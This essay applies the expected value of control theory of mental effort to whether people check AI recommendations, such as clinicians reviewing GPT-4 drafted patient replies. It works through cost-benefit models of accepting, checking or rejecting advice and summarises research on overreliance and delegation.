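# Expected value of control and the decision to check AI advice

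## Checking AI advice as a use of mental effort

Expected value of control (EVC) theory tries to explain how people decide how much mental effort to put into a task. In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed that people weigh the payoff they expect from concentrating, and how likely concentrating is to secure it, against the effort it takes. They based the theory largely on findings from short laboratory tasks. Many people now make a similar choice at work when an AI system recommends something and they can either think hard about the recommendation or go along with it. EVC theory offers one way to explain which they do, but this extension is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have fitted the theory's equation to people reviewing AI advice.

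*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital began receiving AI drafts of replies to some of their patients' messages in the spring of 2024. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote each draft from the patient's message and parts of their chart. The clinician could start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software required the clinician to review a draft before sending it to the patient.

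One exchange concerned a patient with norovirus, a stomach infection, who was going to send in a stool sample. According to the draft, the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and it was best to send the sample after that. But the sample was for calprotectin, a protein that doctors measure as a sign of gut inflammation, and in their own reply the doctor advised waiting four weeks and mentioned further cultures if the value came back high. A lay reader would find nothing wrong with the draft. A doctor in a hurry could have glanced at it and sent it, or ignored it and written from scratch. Compulsory review does not settle which of these happens, because software can only make a doctor open a draft, not think about it.

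AI advice is any recommendation from an AI system that a person remains free to follow or not, such as a diagnosis, a line of code or a drafted sentence. Checking is an effortful attempt to scrutinize such a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, and it can fail. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the word verification for determining whether an answer is correct, and points out that tasks differ greatly in how far they allow it. If an AI system highlights a path out of a maze, a person can trace the path far more quickly than they could search the maze. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't be verified in a comparable way. A list of the factors behind the prediction may explain how the system arrived at it, but a judge who has read the list still does not know whether the prediction is true.

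Passive acceptance is following a recommendation without checking it, whether or not it is correct. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is correct. Passive acceptance and overreliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who sends a correct draft without reading it has accepted it passively but has not overrelied. A doctor who studies a faulty draft, misses the fault and sends it has overrelied despite checking. A doctor who discards every draft unread avoids overreliance but underrelies whenever a draft is correct.

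All of these terms describe what people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. That programmer may or may not trust the system, because people also rely on tools to save time or reduce their workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Measures of trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people follow bad advice.

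Grading reliance by whether the advice proved wrong can count a sensible decision as overreliance, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) bring out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose, for illustration, that AI drafts are right 98 times in 100 and that a tired doctor writing alone is right 95 times in 100. Sending every draft unread then produces fewer errors than writing every reply, but still counts as two cases of overreliance per hundred. Guo and colleagues would instead take the cases where the person and the AI system disagree, and compare how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideally rational person with the same information would. If nothing in the case helped to tell good drafts from bad, it would be rational to follow them all, and the doctor would not be overrelying by this definition. Fok and Weld similarly distinguish between judging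 reliance by its outcome and judging it by whether the strategy was sensible. The outcome version is the usual one, and anyone who knows the right answer can apply it, but a single case of overreliance or passive acceptance does not prove that anyone decided badly.

### The ready answer and the Stroop task

Psychologists use the term "cognitive control" for the processes that keep thought and action on a goal when a habitual or easier response competes. The standard illustration is the Stroop task, in which an experimenter shows people a colour word printed in another colour, such as GREEN in red, and asks them to name the colour of the print. People find it harder to answer "red" than they would if the word and the colour matched. They have no such trouble with the mismatch when asked to read the word aloud.

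The usual explanation for the Stroop effect is that reading is automatic. People shown a colour word printed in a clashing colour will read the word if they are given no instructions. Naming the colour takes control, because the person has to keep the instruction in mind and use it to strengthen the weaker of two responses. Shenhav and colleagues describe a simple network model in which strong connections run from the printed word to speech, and a separate unit, representing the colour-naming task, supports the pathway from colour to speech. If that unit is only weakly active, the word interferes and the answer is slow or wrong. Control can therefore vary in intensity. For someone reviewing AI advice, control intensity is how hard they scrutinize the recommendation.

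The hospital's AI-drafted reply is roughly like the printed word in the Stroop task. It is available before the doctor has formed a response, and sending it takes very little thought. But the doctor's goal is to give this patient a correct answer, which means holding back the draft while working out whether it should be sent.

The comparison is loose in several ways, some of which matter. A Stroop response takes under a second, but reviewing an AI-drafted clinical note takes minutes, according to measurements collected in *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. In that time a person can look something up, get interrupted or give up halfway. Checking also requires knowledge. Anyone who can read and see colours knows enough for the Stroop task, but checking the norovirus reply required knowing what a calprotectin test is for.

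Checking a draft also differs from a Stroop trial in what prompts the effort. On a Stroop trial the two answers clash, and in the model that Shenhav and colleagues describe, the clash signals that more control is needed. A faulty draft produces a clash only if the reader already has another answer in mind. If the fault is an omission, there may be no clash at all. According to *For the record*, omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. Readers who know little about a subject may therefore get the least prompting to check, even though they have the most reason to do so.

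Accepting AI advice is not a habit in the way reading is, at least for someone new to the tool. It is also often the right response, whereas reading the word is always a mistake in the Stroop task, where people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The two cases are still alike in that an easy response is available, and resisting it takes effort that the person may or may not make.

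### What counts as mental effort

Researchers do not agree on a definition of effort. According to Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, some treat it as a force against resistance, some as the use of a limited resource, and some as something between what a person could do and what they actually do. The third view best suits the decision to check AI advice. Hack and colleagues illustrate it with a cyclist who can hold 300 watts for an hour and needs 270 to win a race. Her capacity and the demands of the race set the limits, and her effort helps determine how much power she produces. Fleming, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Measuring cognitive effort without difficulty*, similarly describe cognitive effort as the ability to vary how deeply one engages with a task.

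Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish the effort a person chooses to invest from the effort a task demands. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) separates the mental resources that a task recruits automatically, which depend on its difficulty, from the engagement that a person voluntarily adjusts. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction, between the effort a task required and the effort someone chose to invest. Understanding a forty-page contract demands a lot of effort from any lawyer, but a lawyer who is given an AI summary chooses whether to invest that effort in the contract. Checking AI advice consists of this invested effort.

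Effort also differs from ability. A specialist may see at a glance what a junior doctor has to look up, so both can reach the same correct verdict on a draft with very different amounts of effort. The verdict alone is therefore weak evidence of how hard either of them tried. Time is an unreliable clue to effort, since a draft can sit open on the screen for two minutes while the doctor is on the telephone. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, defined the effort of making a choice as the number of elementary mental operations it takes, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. They treated response times and people's own reports as indicators of that number.

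Difficulty causes the most trouble, because hard tasks usually demand more effort and also go wrong more often. Fleming and colleagues give the example of the N-back, a memory test that requires players to keep more items in mind at each higher level. People who turn down the higher levels even for better pay may dislike the effort, or they may expect to fail and earn nothing. To separate these explanations, the researchers designed a task in which people sort nine digits into odd and even. Only the order of the digits changes, so some sequences require more switching back and forth than others, and each person gets a time limit matched to their own speed.

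The same ambiguity applies to a doctor who accepts a complicated draft without checking it. The doctor may have thought the check would be too tiring, or may have doubted that it would find any errors. An observer would see the same behavior in either case, but the remedies differ. A draft that is easier to read would help in the first case, while in the second the doctor needs a better way of finding errors.

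### Trading accuracy against effort

The idea that people ration their thinking predates both AI advice and EVC theory. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that human minds could not weigh options as exhaustively as theories of choice assumed. Later researchers found that the same person will weigh everything on one occasion and take a shortcut on another. Following earlier cost-benefit work, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, explained the choice between such strategies as a balance between the effort a strategy takes and how well it identifies the best option.

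A hiring problem from Bettman and colleagues illustrates the trade-off. An employer scores four candidates on three qualities and gives each quality a weight.

| | Leadership (weight 6) | Creativity (weight 4) | Experience (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

The thorough method multiplies every score by its weight and adds up the results for each candidate, which takes twelve multiplications and eight additions before the employer can compare the totals. C has the highest total. With a shortcut called the lexicographic rule, the employer looks only at the quality with the largest weight and chooses whoever scores highest on it. This also selects C, after a few comparisons and no multiplication. If C's creativity score is lowered from 6 to 2, C's total drops to 50 and D becomes the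 best candidate. The shortcut still saves a lot of work, but the employer who uses it now chooses C over the better candidate.

On this view, taking a shortcut need not be a lapse. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *Deciding how to decide*, regard using several strategies as a way for people to adapt to limited mental capacity and multiple goals. Kool and colleagues (2010) connect this tradition with research on the internal cost of mental effort, but note that simple strategies might also appeal because they are quick or make a complicated situation manageable, so someone who takes a shortcut may not particularly dislike thinking.

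Cost-benefit accounts of AI use build on this work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) draw on it directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. On their account, a person given an AI recommendation can rely on it, verify it or do the task alone, and tends to choose whichever offers the best return for the effort. They argue against the view that cognitive bias makes overreliance inevitable. People rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email to their boss, they argue, so people must be responding to what is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a strategic choice, which may sound more deliberate than they intend, since they allow that the weighing can be subconscious. They also acknowledge that trust and intrinsic rewards play a part, which they do not explore. Their account is consistent with the observation by Ibrahim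 and colleagues that overreliance is typically unintentional, because a person can choose not to check advice without intending to accept a wrong answer.

Deciding whether to check AI advice is harder than the hiring problem in one respect. The employer can see from the weights how much the shortcut ignores, whereas a doctor reading a fluent draft can only estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The surest way to improve that estimate is to check the draft, which is what the doctor is deciding whether to do. The doctor therefore has to judge whether the draft is worth checking from the evidence already available.

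## The theory of expected value of control

Shenhav and colleagues described the decision about how hard to concentrate with an equation. They took its form from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn which actions bring reward. Researchers in that field give each action a value based on the rewards likely to follow it, and Shenhav and colleagues did the same for acts of concentration.

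In the theory of expected value of control, a "control signal" is a particular act of concentration. It has an identity, which is what the person is trying to do, such as naming the colour of the print in the Stroop task, and an intensity, which is how strongly they concentrate on it. A doctor with an AI-drafted reply could compare it with the patient's chart or look for out-of-date advice. These tasks have different identities, and the doctor could do either with more or less intensity.

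### The equation

The expected value of a control signal is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ [Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ)] − Cost(signal)

The state is the person's current situation, including how difficult the task is and how motivated they are. The outcomes are what might happen next, such as a right answer or a mistake, and the subscript i numbers them. Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) is the probability of an outcome if the person applies that signal in that state. The expected payoff is the sum (Σ) of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. Some values are negative, since a mistake can lose money or cause pain. Cost(signal) is the mental cost of concentrating, which rises with intensity. The formula doesn't multiply this cost by a probability, because a person who concentrates bears it whether or not concentrating works.

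According to the theory, people compare the control signals open to them and choose the one with the highest EVC. An outcome's value includes what it makes possible later:

Value(outcome) = ImmediateReward(outcome) + γ × maxᵢ EVC(signalᵢ, outcome)

This definition is recursive, because value and EVC each depend on the other. Each outcome puts the person in a new state, where they will again choose how to concentrate. The last term is the EVC of the best choice they could make there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts relative to the immediate reward.

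The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how this works. Suppose a person can work on a problem at low, medium or high intensity, and earns a reward only if the answer is right.

| Intensity | Chance of success | Cost | EVC if the reward is 10 | EVC if the reward is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| High | 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 23 |

With a reward of 10, medium intensity is best. High intensity would raise the probability of a right answer by 0.1, which is worth only 1, but it would add 2 to the cost of control. With a reward of 30, the same 0.1 is worth 3, so high intensity is best. Low intensity is best for rewards below 5, medium for rewards between 5 and 20, and high for rewards above 20.

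Now suppose that the chance of success is 0.8 at every intensity. Extra effort doesn't improve the odds, so low intensity is best however large the reward. High stakes justify concentrating only if the person also believes that concentrating helps. Researchers have tested this condition separately.

A harder problem can call for more effort or for less, depending on how much difference effort still makes. If the chances of success fell to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a reward of 10 would give EVCs of 1, 3 and 4, and high intensity would be best. If they fell to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the EVCs would be 0, −0.5 and −2, and low intensity would be best. Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, simulated a memory test in which people see a pattern and then have to pick it out from several similar ones. In their model,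 effort is the number of features a person memorises, and making the test harder made it worthwhile to memorise more.

Future rewards can also change the best choice. Suppose a right answer to the problem worth 10 lets the person go on to the problem worth 30, and a wrong answer ends the game. The best EVC on the later problem is 23. If γ is 0.9, a right answer now is worth 10 + 0.9 × 23, or 30.7, so high intensity is best even though the immediate reward is 10.

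### Monitoring, specification and regulation

Shenhav and colleagues divide cognitive control into three functions. Monitoring tracks how the task is going. A mistake, a slow response or a conflict between two possible answers can indicate that the person needs to concentrate harder, while a new opportunity can be a reason to change tasks. Specification is the choice of identity and intensity, which the equation describes. Regulation carries out that choice, for instance by strengthening the pathway from colour to speech in the Stroop task.

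This division is useful for thinking about AI advice because it separates failures that look alike from the outside. A doctor who sends a faulty draft may have noticed nothing to suggest a problem, which would be a failure of monitoring. Another doctor may have judged that a close reading was not worth the effort. A third may have decided to read closely but been unable to keep it up. Raising the penalty for mistakes most directly affects the second doctor.

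### Why concentrating should cost anything

The equation assumes that control has a cost of its own, apart from the time it takes or the risk of failing. Shenhav and colleagues base this assumption on experiments in which people avoided tasks that demanded control, sometimes delaying a goal or giving up a reward to do so. According to *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), researchers widely agree that mental effort is aversive, but not on why.

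One proposal is that people avoid concentrating because it uses up fuel such as glucose, just as they avoid running when they could walk. But the brain's total energy use seems to change only mildly during mental work, according to *Integrated control of non-motor and motor efforts during perceptual decision-making*. *Motivation dynamically increases noise resistance by internal feedback during movement* notes that brain scans do show more metabolic activity during complex tasks, and its own model relies on metabolic costs. Yet it still considers it arguably more plausible that precise thinking is limited because the same neurons could be doing something else.

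That alternative is an opportunity cost. By concentrating on one task, a person gives up what they could have gained by using the same capacity on another. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* attributes this idea to Kurzban and colleagues. It also describes a proposal by Kool and Botvinick that mental leisure is valuable in itself, so concentrating means giving up something enjoyable.

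Another explanation starts from the fact that different tasks often use the same representations in the brain. Sharing them helps people apply what they learn in one task to another, but it also means that two tasks performed at once can interfere. *Cognitive Reserve?* describes Shenhav's suggestion that the brain limits control to prevent this interference, rather than because it is short of energy. A feeling of cost would then discourage people from using their limited capacity on tasks that are not worth it. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* adds that the parts of the brain that support effort may weaken with continued use.

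These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different predictions for a doctor reviewing AI drafts. If effort weakens the system that supports it, the cost of checking should rise as a shift goes on. If the cost is an opportunity cost, it should rise when other patients are waiting, even at the start of the day. The EVC equation is compatible with either because it includes a cost without explaining where the cost comes from. This makes the theory flexible, but the equation alone cannot predict when the cost of checking will feel high.

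Researchers also disagree about whether the feeling of effort measures cost at all. *When do we experience effort?* rejects the popular view that it does. EVC theory could be true even if that view is wrong, since the equation requires only that costs influence what people do. Someone could respond to a cost without having a feeling that measures it accurately.

### Deciding how hard to decide

People rarely seem to multiply probabilities by values before deciding whether to concentrate. If they did, the calculation would itself take effort, and deciding how much effort to put into it would require another calculation, and so on. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes this infinite regress as a problem for early models that assumed people had unlimited ability to deliberate about their own thinking. Shenhav and colleagues left open how the brain might approximate EVC and how much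 effort estimating it might take.

Computer scientists study a related problem called metareasoning, which is choosing which computations to run when computing power is limited. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* treats the choice of cognitive control as a metareasoning problem. But finding the best way to ration computation can itself take so much computation that one of the field's founders eventually abandoned the approach, according to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026).

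Chen and colleagues propose that a brain could learn in advance which thoughts tend to be worth having. They trained an artificial neural network to choose between items, such as snacks, whose values were uncertain. At each step, the network could choose an item or take a small penalty for a noisy clue about one of them. Training rewarded it for good choices and subtracted the penalties. The researchers then fixed the network's connections and tested it. Like people whose eye movements were recorded in an earlier experiment, it tended to sample items it had sampled less, and when there were three items, it soon sampled the worst one less.

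During training, the network learned a policy for how much to think, which it could then apply with little computation instead of solving the whole problem at each choice. This is a good answer to the claim that a regress makes cost-benefit control impossible, although it doesn't show that people learn in the same way. The policy also took a great deal of training and might not work in situations unlike those it was trained on. A doctor's sense of which drafts need a second look could also be a learned policy, and its quality would then depend on what the doctor had been able to learn from earlier drafts.

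A more modest reply is that people act as if they had compared the costs and benefits, whatever process they actually use. Shenhav and colleagues go further and propose that the brain estimates EVC. But to predict whether a doctor will check a draft, it may be enough that the doctor's effort changes with the stakes, the chance of success and the cost roughly as the equation implies.

### Whether the cost explains anything

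The theory can also seem circular. Suppose a doctor sends one draft unread and reads the next one closely. One could say that checking was too much effort the first time but not the second. If the only evidence for this is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, nothing the doctor does could count against the theory.

One reply is that the equation makes some predictions even when nobody knows the cost. In the example above, raising the reward from 10 to 30 adds 12 to the EVC of low intensity, 16 to medium and 18 to high. The higher intensities gain more because they are more likely to earn the reward. This holds whatever the three costs are, so a larger reward should never shift the best choice to a lower intensity. If people reliably concentrated less when more was at stake, and nothing else had changed, the equation would be wrong. In practice, it is hard to change only the stakes, since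 a large reward might also make someone nervous and reduce their chance of success.

Another reply is to measure the cost of effort in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. The amount of money someone gives up to avoid a demanding task estimates what the effort costs them. If that estimate also predicts how hard they work on a different task, the theory has explained something. The theory would fail this test if a person's effort costs were unrelated across tasks.

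Shenhav and colleagues also cite evidence from brain activity. In work by McGuire and Botvinick, the more a demanding task engaged a particular brain region, the more people later avoided that task. Botvinick and colleagues found that stronger activity in the same region during demanding work predicted that the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward, would respond less to payment afterwards. They took this as a sign that effort had made the money worth less to the person. These measures are separate from task performance, but their meaning depends on what the brain region does, which researchers dispute.

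Even when cost can be measured, a single choice can have several explanations, as with the doctor who accepts a complicated draft unchecked. Suppose that the person in the numerical example works at low intensity for a reward of 10. The cost of effort may be three times what the table shows, which would make the EVCs 3, 2 and −3. The reward may be worth less than 5 to them. Or they may believe that trying harder won't change their chance of success. Stolicyn and colleagues separate these possibilities in their model of depression, which has different terms for the value of each outcome, the cost of effort and the person's belief that effort affects the result. Their results come from simulations, which can show what each change would do but not which one is responsible in a given patient. To find that out, an experimenter has to vary one term while holding the others constant.

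### The dispute over the brain region

EVC theory began as an account of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Shenhav and colleagues proposed that the dACC monitors the situation, estimates EVC and specifies a control signal, which other regions put into effect. They cite an experiment by Kouneiher and colleagues in which dACC activity rose with task difficulty and with the money at stake. They also cite a study by Sheth and colleagues of patients who had surgery on the region. Before the operation, they responded faster to a conflicting stimulus if the previous one had also been conflicting, but this adjustment disappeared afterwards.

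In 2020, Vassena and colleagues challenged the theory with a brain-scanning experiment. Twenty-two people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of abstract images, whose monetary values they had already learned. The researchers compared EVC theory with a model in which the dACC responds to surprise. By their reading of EVC theory, the region should have been least active when the choice was easy or the options were worth about the same. The surprise model predicted high activity both when the options were similar and when one was far better, because very easy choices were rare. In *The surprising role of anterior cingulate in motivated control*, Alexander and Vassena report that the scans supported the surprise model and that no region appeared to compute the best control signal.

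Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, dispute whether this was a fair test. Shenhav is one of the theory's originators, so he has a stake in the answer. They mainly object to the version of EVC theory that Vassena and colleagues tested, in which people lower their decision threshold (the amount of evidence they need before committing to an answer) on difficult choices to make sure they answer in time. Earlier accounts of control predicted that people would raise the threshold, since a person with conflicting evidence can avoid mistakes by waiting for more. Ritz and colleagues also ask why someone who already knew which option was better would need to use the options' values to control the decision.

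When Ritz and colleagues reanalysed the data using the original method, they also found lower thresholds on difficult choices. But the model behind that result mispredicted the spread of response times, and a model with no adjustable control fitted the choices and response times better. The 2020 study's predictions about the brain relied on a form of control that people may not have been using. This weakens the study's case against EVC theory, but it does not show that the dACC computes EVC.

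Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, argue that EVC theory does not account for the region's response to surprise, while the surprise model has trouble explaining studies in which the region responded to mental effort although nothing surprising had happened. They propose a model that tracks surprise and uses what it learns to set the level of control. In simulations, it reproduced findings from a fast choice task like the 2020 one, a memory task and a foraging task. Their simulation of the fast choice task also assumes that control can lower the decision threshold. Ritz and colleagues later questioned this assumption, but Vriens and colleagues got the same results with a different model of the decision.

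Vriens and colleagues favour a model that differs from that of Shenhav and colleagues on what the dACC does, but in both models people weigh the benefit of control against its cost. No term in the EVC equation refers to a brain region, so its predictions about effort are the same whichever region or regions do the computation. Evidence that people ignore the stakes, or try just as hard when trying makes no difference, would be much more damaging to the theory as an account of behaviour.

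The dispute affects one reply to the charge of circularity. If activity in the dACC reflects surprise as well as effort, it is a poor measure of the cost of effort. Measuring how much reward people will give up to avoid a demanding task doesn't have this problem, and it is also easier to do with someone who is reviewing AI advice.

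## A model of when a user checks AI advice

Applying the EVC equation to AI advice first requires defining the control signals. In the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a user who receives a recommendation can accept it, check it, or ignore it and solve the problem alone. Each of these options is a signal identity. Checking also varies in intensity, from a glance at a draft to a line-by-line comparison with a patient's chart. The outcomes are a right answer and a wrong one, and their values are what the user gains or loses from each. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people handle AI-generated content, has a similar structure. Each simulated user accepts, verifies or discards an item depending on their trust in it, the stakes and how much effort they have left.

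### Accept or solve alone

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, analyse a simpler choice with no option to check. The user sees the AI system's answer and a confidence level that matches how often such answers are right. They can accept the answer or solve the problem from scratch. A right answer earns γ (here a reward, not the discount factor in the EVC equation) and a wrong one costs β. Solving the problem takes effort worth λ, whether or not the user gets it right. If P_AI is the AI system's chance of being right and P_H is the user's, accepting is worth P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β and solving is worth P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ. The user therefore does at least as well by accepting when

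P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose γ and β are both 1, λ is 0.2 and the user is right 85% of the time. The threshold is then 75%, so the user should accept the answer of an AI system that is right 76% of the time. Accepting the answer is worth 0.52, and solving the problem alone is worth 0.50. By accepting, the user loses nine percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.18, but saves effort worth 0.2. If the reward and the penalty were ten times as large and the effort stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 84% and the user should solve the problem alone.

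Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, meaning that the user accepts advice when their own judgment would be more accurate. This is different from following a particular piece of wrong advice. Their main point is that overreliance requires no mistake about the AI system, since the user in the model knows both probabilities and weighs them correctly. This follows from assuming that effort counts against checking, so it can't show that real users reason this way, although Holstein and colleagues also ran an experiment on incentives.

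The missing option matters because, in this model, someone who doesn't accept the AI system's answer gets no use out of it. Many tasks don't work that way. A doctor, for instance, can compare a draft reply with the chart and correct one sentence.

### Adding the option to check

The following model is an illustration that applies the EVC equation to checking a single recommendation. The recommendation is wrong with probability p, and the user loses L if a wrong one goes through. If there is an error, a user who checks with intensity s detects it with probability 1 − e^(−ks), where k is the rate at which effort raises the chance of detection. Returns diminish. When k is 1, one unit of effort catches 63% of errors, two units catch 86% and three catch 95%. Each unit costs the user c. Compared with accepting the recommendation unchecked, checking is worth

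EVC(s) = pL(1 − e^(−ks)) − cs

A little more effort brings in kpLe^(−ks) per unit and costs c per unit. The user should keep going until the two are equal, which happens at

s* = ln(kpL/c)/k

If kpL is no larger than c, even the first moment of checking has no net benefit, so the best level of effort is zero. The table uses L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25.

| Error probability p | Best effort s* | Share of errors caught | Errors that slip through, per 100 recommendations | Expected loss plus cost of effort |
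|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.08 | 87.5% | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 1.39 | 75% | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 0.20 |

When the error probability p falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the final answers contain just as many errors as before. This is because the user stops checking when the chance that an error is present and undetected has fallen to c/(kL), here 2.5%. Beyond that point, more checking would reduce the expected loss by less than the cost of the effort. The stopping point depends on the cost of effort, the effectiveness of checking and the loss, but not on p, so a user with a worse AI system has to check more to reach it. Each halving of p saves 0.69 units of effort, so the user gains from a better system even though the final answers are no more accurate. Once p is below 2.5%, the user doesn't check at all, and any further improvement in the AI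 system reduces errors in the final answers.

Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, derives nearly the same model in *Counting the Bandages* but measures losses in minutes. The mathematics comes from search theory, where Koopman worked out how long to look for something that may not be there. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it through loses 600 minutes. The worker should stop checking once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Well above that level, making the AI system ten times as accurate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft and leaves the rate of uncaught errors unchanged.

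These results depend on the assumption that every unit of effort costs the same, which EVC theory doesn't require. Shenhav and colleagues assumed only that the cost rises with intensity. Suppose instead that checking costs 0.125s², so that the first units of effort cost almost nothing and each further unit costs more than the last. A little checking is then worthwhile however reliable the AI system is, and effort shrinks gradually as p falls instead of stopping altogether. With the other numbers unchanged, 3.0% of recommendations are wrong and go uncaught when p is 0.10, 2.1% when it is 0.05 and 1.2% when it is 0.02. An experiment that found a gradual decline in checking would therefore be evidence against the linear cost, but not against EVC theory. Under either cost, users check less as the AI system improves and catch a smaller share of its errors.

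The user can act only on an estimate of p. If the true value is 0.10 and the user believes it is 0.05, they apply 0.69 units of effort and miss errors in 5% of recommendations. If they believe it is 0.02, they don't check at all and miss errors in 10%. Overestimating p wastes effort but catches more errors, and in this model it leads to a smaller loss than underestimating p. Lijo calculates that when errors are common enough, the loss from trusting an AI system ten times too much is almost five times the loss from trusting it ten times too little. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, the overtrusting worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the overall loss is 33.5 minutes once the time other people spend dealing with the extra errors is included.

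Considering one recommendation at a time also leaves out the future-value term in the EVC equation, because a check can help the user estimate p for later recommendations. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, suggests that as error rates fall, checking becomes less useful for catching errors and more useful for keeping trust in line with the system's accuracy. Learning how accurate the system is can take many checks. By a standard formula that Lijo uses, a user would need to check 119 recommendations and find no errors to be 95% confident that p was below 2.5%, even if their checks never missed an error.

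### Rejecting good advice

Checking can do harm if it leads the user to reject advice that was correct. Let f be the chance that a check has this effect on a correct recommendation, and M the resulting loss. For any s above zero,

EVC(s) = pL(1 − e^(−ks)) − (1 − p)fM − cs

The new term doesn't depend on s, so it affects whether the user should check but not how hard. Suppose f is 0.02 and M is 5. When p is 0.10, the term takes 0.09 off a net benefit of 0.40, and checking is still worthwhile. When p is 0.05, it takes 0.095 off a net benefit of 0.08, and the user does better not to check. The user then accepts every wrong recommendation. In this example, halving the AI system's error rate doubles the share of recommendations that are wrong and accepted, from 2.5% to 5%.

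Any fixed effort needed to start a check, such as logging in to a second system to see the patient's records, has a similar effect. The size of f is uncertain and may vary with the effort spent checking. A quick look might raise a doubt that a longer look would settle, so deeper checking would then be worth more than the equation implies. But as p falls, there are always fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake.

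### Sudden changes in behaviour

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes all three options in one model: doing a task by hand, delegating it unchecked, and delegating it and checking. A worker chooses the probability of handing the task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. One version of the model uses the same detection curve as above, and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. The best policy is always one of these three, and which one depends on how good the worker is at finding errors and how much effort the task takes them.

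For workers who wouldn't check, the condition for delegating is the same as the accept-or-solve inequality. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI system 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure is worth −6, so the ten-point difference in accuracy is worth 1.4. A worker who is very poor at finding errors should do the task by hand if the effort it takes is worth less than 1.4, and delegate it unchecked if the effort is worth more. The gain from delegating is the same for every task, so the worker should delegate either all of them or none.

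When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty also makes changes in behavior look more gradual. A hospital might therefore see unchecked acceptance rise gradually even if each doctor switched abruptly on each type of message. This makes it hard to test for sudden changes with data from a whole workforce.

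Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 X-ray cases with and without AI. They assume that the clinician checked the optimal amount and infer from this how much the clinician valued a correct diagnosis. The exercise therefore can't be used to test whether clinicians check optimally, and Huang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also excluded cases in which a clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI diagnosis, about 4.9% of the total, because their model includes no penalty for rejecting good advice.

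### The user's interest and everyone else's

Accepting advice unchecked can be best for the user without being best for everyone the errors affect, because L in the checking model is only the user's own loss. Suppose that an uncaught error causes a doctor a loss of 10 in complaints and extra work, but causes the doctor and the patient a combined loss of 100. When p is 0.02, the doctor does best not to check, and 2% of the drafts go out wrong. If the whole loss is counted, the best choice is for the doctor to apply 2.08 units of effort, which would cut this to 0.25%. The combined loss from errors and effort would fall from 2 to 0.77 per draft, but the doctor would make all of the effort and receive only a small part of the benefit.

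Huang and colleagues make the same distinction by giving the institution its own values for success, failure and the worker's effort. With their numbers, a more accurate AI system can lead to worse work. One example is a worker who is very poor at finding errors and values the effort of doing the task at −1. When the AI system is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and gets 75% right. If the system improves to 70%, working by hand is still five points more accurate, but those points are worth only 0.7 to the worker, who now delegates without checking. The success rate falls to 70%, and the worker is better off by 0.3. The institution has more at stake, so it loses 1.3 from the extra failures and gains only 0.3 from the effort saved.

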